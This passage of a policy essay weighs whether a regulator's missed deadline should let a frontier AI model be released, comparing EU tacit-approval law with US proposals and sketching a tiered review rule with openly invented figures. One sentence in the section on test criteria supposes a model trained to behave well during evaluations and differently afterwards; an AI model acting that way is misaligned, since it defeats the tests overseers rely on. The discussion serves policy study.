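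These limits protect a company from an emergency power that never ends, but they carry some of the danger of tacit approval. A model could return to use because an official was late, even though nobody had found that the risk was gone. By contrast, when a developer asks the Secretary to lift an order, the bill requires an answer within 14 days, but a late answer does not lift the order.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Officials could not informally block a model for that reason, though perhaps they could still do so by citing another.

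ARI would rely more on the government. Federal examiners would test models and inspect developers' safety practices on a schedule, without a fixed window before each release. Senior officials could halt dangerous work immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit. The government could meet the very short 72-hour deadline by filing a petition, without finishing its evaluation of the model.

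ARI proposes the opposite default, under which further development or deployment should stop if the government and a developer disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, until they resolve the dispute. This comes closest of all the American proposals to a rule that an unanswered safety question keeps a model off the market. But it applies only once someone has raised a dispute, so it would not catch a danger that the examiners never had time to look for. ARI also sets no time limit for resolving a dispute, so a developer could wait as long as an applicant with no silence rule.

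The table lists the November essay under Amodei's name and the other entries under the relevant law or organisation. None of the entries for OpenAI, Anthropic, ARI and the FRONTIER Act requires an official's explicit approval for every release.

| Rule or proposal | Who reviews | How long | What silence or a missed deadline means | Who can block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 60 (in force) | National market surveillance authority | 30 days | The test is approved, unless national law has no tacit approval | The same authority |
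| AI Act, Article 60a (in force) | National authority for the product | No period in the article | The test may not start | The same authority |
| US executive order, June 2026 | Federal agencies, if the developer offers access | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No legal effect; the developer may go ahead | Nobody, under this order |
| OpenAI | CAISI | A limit set by Congress | The developer may deploy without penalty | Nobody |
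| Khan's alternative | CAISI | The same limit plus an extension | The developer waits until the extension ends | No veto proposed |
| Anthropic | Independent evaluator, then a government agency | Sufficient time, with no fixed number of days | Too little time for the evaluator is a violation; if the agency does nothing, the model stays available | The agency or a court, after a violation |
| Amodei, November 2026 | Outside testers and evaluators inside the companies | Perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next | The wait is apparently a fixed pause, not a deadline for a decision | The government, for risky training |
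| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifier, for the largest developers | Reports at least every six months | No effect on release; emergency orders lapse after 45 or 90 days unless the Secretary acts | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency |
| ARI | Government examiners, later joined by private verifiers | Scheduled examinations | An emergency halt lapses after 72 hours without a court petition; a disputed safeguard stops work | Senior officials, subject to a court |

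## What the exceptions suggest for dangerous AI capabilities

None of the main American proposals requires an official to approve every frontier model before release. The exceptions to tacit approval in Europe suggest an argument for requiring explicit approval in some cases:

1. Legislators who made tacit approval their general rule still required an explicit decision for many activities whose harm would be grave, hard to reverse, or borne by outsiders.
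2. Those features of the harm were good reasons for the exceptions.
3. Some AI capabilities could cause harm with the same features.
4. A missed deadline should therefore not clear a model that has one of those capabilities.

Other people have argued for parts of this. The European Commission's handbook singled out lasting environmental harm, and the French minister Marylise Lebranchu promised exceptions for serious harm to safety, health or the environment. Anthropic supports the third premise, describing the possible harm from the four risks in its framework, such as biological weapons, as "severe, difficult to reverse". Khan argues that a regulator's overload should not result in automatic permission, which is close to the conclusion but doesn't rely on European law. The rest is inference: that the scattered exceptions share a rationale, that the rationale was sound, and that it also applies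 to software.

### What the exceptions were for

Few of France's discretionary exceptions protected health, the environment or heritage, and many existed for convenience. This is awkward for the first premise, because a critic could say that ministries exempted whatever suited them and that reactors happened to be on the list. But the premise is about how the law treated dangerous activities, so a counterexample would be a dangerous activity that authorities could approve by staying silent, not an exception for boat registration.

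The first premise describes a strong tendency, but it has some counterexamples. In France, silence can renew a permit to shred scrapped cars, and the EU no longer requires written authorisation for gene therapy trials, though in both cases somebody has already assessed the operator or the science. The EU AI Act's 30-day rule is a stronger counterexample, because a test plan can be approved under it without anyone having read the plan. Legislators may have accepted this because the authority can stop the test.

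The second premise is harder to establish because legislators seldom gave reasons for individual exceptions. The Court of Justice did give reasons in its pollution cases, but it relied on the need for an investigation, not on how serious the harm would be.

This reasoning suits AI better than a general appeal to danger does. Evaluators cannot tell from a model's description whether the model can help someone make a pathogen, so they have to test it, sometimes with its safeguards removed. If the deadline passes before they finish, nobody has the information the review was meant to provide. As with the French camera permits, an explicit decision can also set conditions, such as which customers get access first.

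### Recalling a model

How well the third premise holds depends partly on how the developer releases the model. If the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers, and no order can recall those copies. Khan points out that the developer also cannot observe incidents once the weights are public. Withdrawing a mistaken tacit approval, the usual remedy, therefore achieves very little.

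The developer of a hosted model keeps the weights on its own servers and can cut off customers' access. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. If a government can have a model switched off, a mistaken approval seems closer to the case of the unsafe climbing wall, which can be closed, than to that of the polluted aquifer, which is hard to clean up.

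But switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it. Someone who has obtained instructions for making a pathogen still has them. Withdrawal also depends on somebody noticing the danger in time, and experience with medicines is discouraging. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) cites a study of new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

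A thief could also copy the weights of a hosted model. Anthropic warns in its framework that a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if someone can steal it. Theft can happen before release, when a rule about release offers no protection.

Many victims, such as patients at a hospital whose computers fail in a cyberattack, would have no connection with the developer. The Sénat committee regards informing third parties as inseparable from their right to an effective remedy. A neighbour may at least notice a building site, but people usually can't tell when a model puts them at risk.

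The third premise is therefore strongest for a model that has a dangerous capability and published weights. It is weaker for a hosted model, but still plausible if the harm could happen quickly. It does not cover every frontier model, since a model that is merely better at translation is not necessarily dangerous.

### Tests without agreed criteria

A planning officer can compare a drawing with written rules, but an AI evaluator has much less to compare a model against. Carpenter and Ezell note that drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how likely they are. It is unclear whether anyone can usefully estimate the probability of harms from AI. Testers tend to study dangers they have already imagined. Banks ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach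 an advanced model to behave well during tests and differently afterwards.

Khan adds that evaluators have no agreed methods even for measuring cyber and biological capabilities. An official who must decide explicitly might therefore decide arbitrarily.

Events in the United States in 2026 make this a practical concern. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said in June that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. The government finalised a testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the resulting system arbitrary but agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models.

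However, tacit approval would not supply the missing criteria. If evaluators can't tell whether a model is safe, a missed deadline does not make it safer. If they had to make an explicit decision, they would at least have to state which tests they ran and what remained uncertain.

The power to refuse may also improve the tests. Carpenter and Ezell argue that companies test more when a regulator is likely to demand stronger evidence than they would need for themselves. The regulator can also require particular methods because it controls access to the market. But the objection still partly holds, because a test that misses most dangerous models may not be worth a long wait.

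### A reviewer with too few staff

The United States already requires explicit decisions on new chemicals. Under the amended Toxic Substances Control Act, a company may not manufacture a new chemical until the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has ruled on its risks. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the reviews the EPA completed from 2017 through 2022. The EPA typically met the 90-day deadline less than 10% of the time, and said the main reason was a lack of resources, including staff.

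GAO's *EPA’s New Chemicals Program Could Improve Safety If Better Managed* reports that some manufacturers said delays had damaged relations with customers and made it harder to enter the market. GAO warned that the delays could favour existing chemicals over new ones that might be safer. A reviewer of AI models with the same record of delays could keep an older model in use while one with better safeguards waited. Tacit refusal would at least give the developer a decision to challenge, but if a court annulled it, somebody would still have to examine the model.

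The best reply is to give developers a remedy for delay that does not allow the model to be released. The Dutch penalty payment does this by charging the authority for late decisions. A court order requiring the authority to decide would address the delay more directly.

The workload should also be manageable at first. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers and suggests that the government could test their models itself. For comparison, Carpenter and Ezell report that US government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. But Khan expects that the number of model versions could grow. Much of the necessary expertise is also inside the companies, and a court can't supply it by ordering an agency to answer.

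### A reviewer who cannot refuse

The analogy has a different problem if the reviewer has no veto. CAISI has none under OpenAI's plan, so its silence cannot count as permission. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation also requires a veto, along with compulsory testing.

A missed deadline would still have an effect. The developer could not release the model publicly until CAISI finished or ran out of time, so CAISI's silence would lift a temporary restriction, even though nobody had the power to make that restriction permanent.

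If the reviewer has no veto, the argument supports a narrower rule that a model with a dangerous capability should wait until someone has completed the evaluation. The developer could then release it against the reviewer's advice, but the public would know what the advice was. Explicit approval requires a body that can refuse. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted to give Washington that power, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

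### What waiting costs

Whether a model should wait for an explicit decision depends partly on two costs. Approval on silence costs less when

p × H × (1 − r) < d × t

Here p is the chance that the unreviewed model is unsafe, H is the harm it would cause if so, and r is the share of that harm that withdrawing the model could avoid. Each day of delay causes a loss of d, and t is the number of extra days the developer must wait after the deadline because silence does not count as approval. The left side is the expected harm from releasing the model unreviewed, and the right side is the loss from waiting.

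All the figures in the table are invented.

| | Minor update | Model with a dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is unsafe (p) | 0.1% | 1% |
| Harm if unsafe (H) | $20 million | $100 billion |
| Share avoidable by withdrawal (r) | 90% | 20% |
| **Expected harm from silence** | **$2,000** | **$800 million** |
| Cost of a day's delay (d) | $200,000 | $10 million |
| Extra days (t) | 20 | 30 |
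| **Cost of waiting** | **$4 million** | **$300 million** |
| Cheaper rule | Approval on silence | Explicit decision |

For the minor update, waiting costs 2,000 times as much as the expected harm. If the developer published the weights, r would fall to zero, but the expected harm would rise only to $20,000. Irreversibility alone does not justify a wait when the expected harm is small.

For the dangerous model, waiting is worthwhile for up to 80 extra days. At that point the cost of delay also reaches $800 million, and with any longer delay, approval on silence would be cheaper. Requiring an explicit decision therefore makes sense only if something limits how long the reviewer can take.

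The comparison also assumes that the review would catch every unsafe model. If it caught only 30% of them, waiting would prevent $240 million of expected harm, less than the $300 million cost of the delay. This part of the objection about immature tests still holds.

A bigger problem is that nobody knows p or H. Suppose informed estimates of p range from 0.1% to 5%, and estimates of H from $10 billion to $1 trillion. The expected harm could then be from $8 million to $40 billion, so the comparison could favour either rule.

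Averaging does not solve this. If there is a 90% chance that H is $10 billion and a 10% chance that it is $1 trillion, the average is $109 billion, and $100 billion of that comes from the guess about the worst case. Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine the end of the world does not by itself justify the strictest rule. They say regulators should also consider how people would respond to a disaster.

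The formula is more useful for finding the value of p at which the answer changes. With the other figures in the table fixed, an explicit decision is worthwhile if p is above 0.375%, or about one in 270. Reviewers may be able to judge whether the risk is clearly above or below that level even if they cannot agree on a number.

A developer and a regulator may also disagree about p in good faith. If the developer puts it at 0.1%, the expected harm is $80 million and release looks sensible, but it doesn't if the regulator's estimate of 1% is right. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) analyse this kind of disagreement in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* and find that a tax reflecting the harm to society does not produce the best outcome, partly because the regulator cannot observe what developers expect. They propose first choosing between immediate release and a limited trial, then using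 the trial's results to decide whether to release the model publicly or withdraw it. Under their policy, the decision after a trial depends on its results, whereas approval through a lapsed deadline would not.

Another economic paper, *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022), studies activities that people can test before adopting and withdraw after enough bad news. It concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. But that conclusion concerns how much evidence an official should demand, and a lenient official can still give an explicit answer. Withdrawal is also much less useful once a developer has published a model's weights.

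Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are hard to undo and whose effects become clearer only after the activity begins. Many AI models fit this description, so regulators have a reason to be careful before release, but even a careful review will miss some dangers.

The harm from delay is uncertain too. Amodei (2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*) opposes a pause in AI development partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because a pause would delay benefits such as better medicine. A short wait for one model would do far less harm than a general pause, but d should include more than the developer's lost revenue.

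### A graded rule

A law could treat a regulator's silence as approval for some models but not others, as the EU does with its risk classes for modified micro-organisms. In the United States, this would probably require an act of Congress. Just Security notes that the administration could not have created a mandatory preclearance system without statutory authority.

One version might work as follows, with invented periods:

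| Tier | Models covered | Time for review | Effect of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | No greater capability in the tested risk areas than a model the agency has already examined, and safeguards at least as strong | None | The developer may release after notifying the agency |
| Deadline | Greater capability, or weaker safeguards, but below every danger threshold | 30 days, plus one extension of up to 15 | The developer may release |
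| Decision | At or above a danger threshold, or too uncertain to classify | 60 days, plus one extension of up to 30 | The developer may not release, but can go to court |

The tests would cover the four risks in Anthropic's framework. The condition about safeguards is also adapted from that framework, which would require a public report when a developer releases a model with weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one.

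In the two tiers with a review period, that period would start once the agency had a complete file: a working copy of the model, a version without safeguards, the developer's test results, and the release plan. The file would also need a short screening report from an outside evaluator whom the agency chose at random, so that the effect of silence in the deadline tier would never depend only on the developer's own classification. The agency would have five days to list anything missing, after which further requests would not pause the review period.

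The agency could extend the period once if it notified the developer before the period expired and published its reasons. Overload would be an acceptable reason, though it isn't under the Services Directive, because a rush of releases is one of the dangers the extension must cover. Publishing the reasons would also show Congress when the agency needed more staff.

Suppose a developer wants to publish the weights of a new model. The evaluator finds that, without safeguards, the model crosses the threshold for cyberattacks, which puts it in the decision tier. The developer submits the file on day 0 but leaves out the version without safeguards. The agency points this out on day 2, and the developer completes the file on day 6. The 60-day period starts then and ends on day 66. On day 60 the agency extends it by 30 days, to day 96.

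The agency has not decided by the end of day 96, so the developer is not allowed to release the model. The developer goes to court, and on day 106 the judge orders the agency to decide within 14 days. On day 120 the agency allows hosted access for customers whose identity the developer has checked, but does not allow the developer to publish the weights. The agency gives reasons for both parts of its decision, and the developer can challenge the refusal.

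The developer waited 24 days beyond the deadline. At the invented cost of $10 million a day, the delay cost $240 million, well below the $800 million of expected harm. If the agency had ignored the court's order, it would have owed a daily penalty, but the judge could not have approved the model in the agency's place. Doing so would have released a model that nobody had finished evaluating.

### How each side could game it

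A developer would gain most by keeping a model below the danger thresholds. It might give the evaluator a version without tools, then later add tools that make the model much more capable. Carpenter and Ezell warn that such additions, and further training, can change a model's risk after approval. So the evaluator should test the model with the best tools available, and if a later change makes the model more capable, the changed version should count as a new model.

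The developer could also split a large upgrade into ten small ones. The notice tier guards against this by comparing each version with the last one the agency examined, which may be older than the last release. A developer could also exploit the deadline tier by flooding the agency with files. A limit of one pending file per developer would help, although several companies might still submit at once. A company could use a powerful model internally and never apply to release it, so the rule would need a separate provision for internal use.

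An overworked agency might refuse models just before the deadline to avoid missing it. Requiring the agency to give reasons and allowing a quick appeal would make this harder. The agency might also treat too many models as uncertain and push them into the decision tier. Clear thresholds would reduce the temptation, but they may take years to settle. Khan notes that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later.

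Political misuse would be more serious. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, argues that a government that controls whether a company can earn revenue can extract concessions from it, including restrictions on speech. The Center for American Progress imagines a president holding back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested. It wants any restriction to be subject to compulsory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

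Anthropic suggests holding models of equal capability to the same standards. The graded rule could also limit the agency to conditions that address one of the four risks, and require it to publish them. But some evidence about cyberattacks or biological weapons would be classified, so an agency that wanted to block a model for political reasons could claim that secret tests had shown the model to be dangerous. A court would need access to those tests to check the claim.
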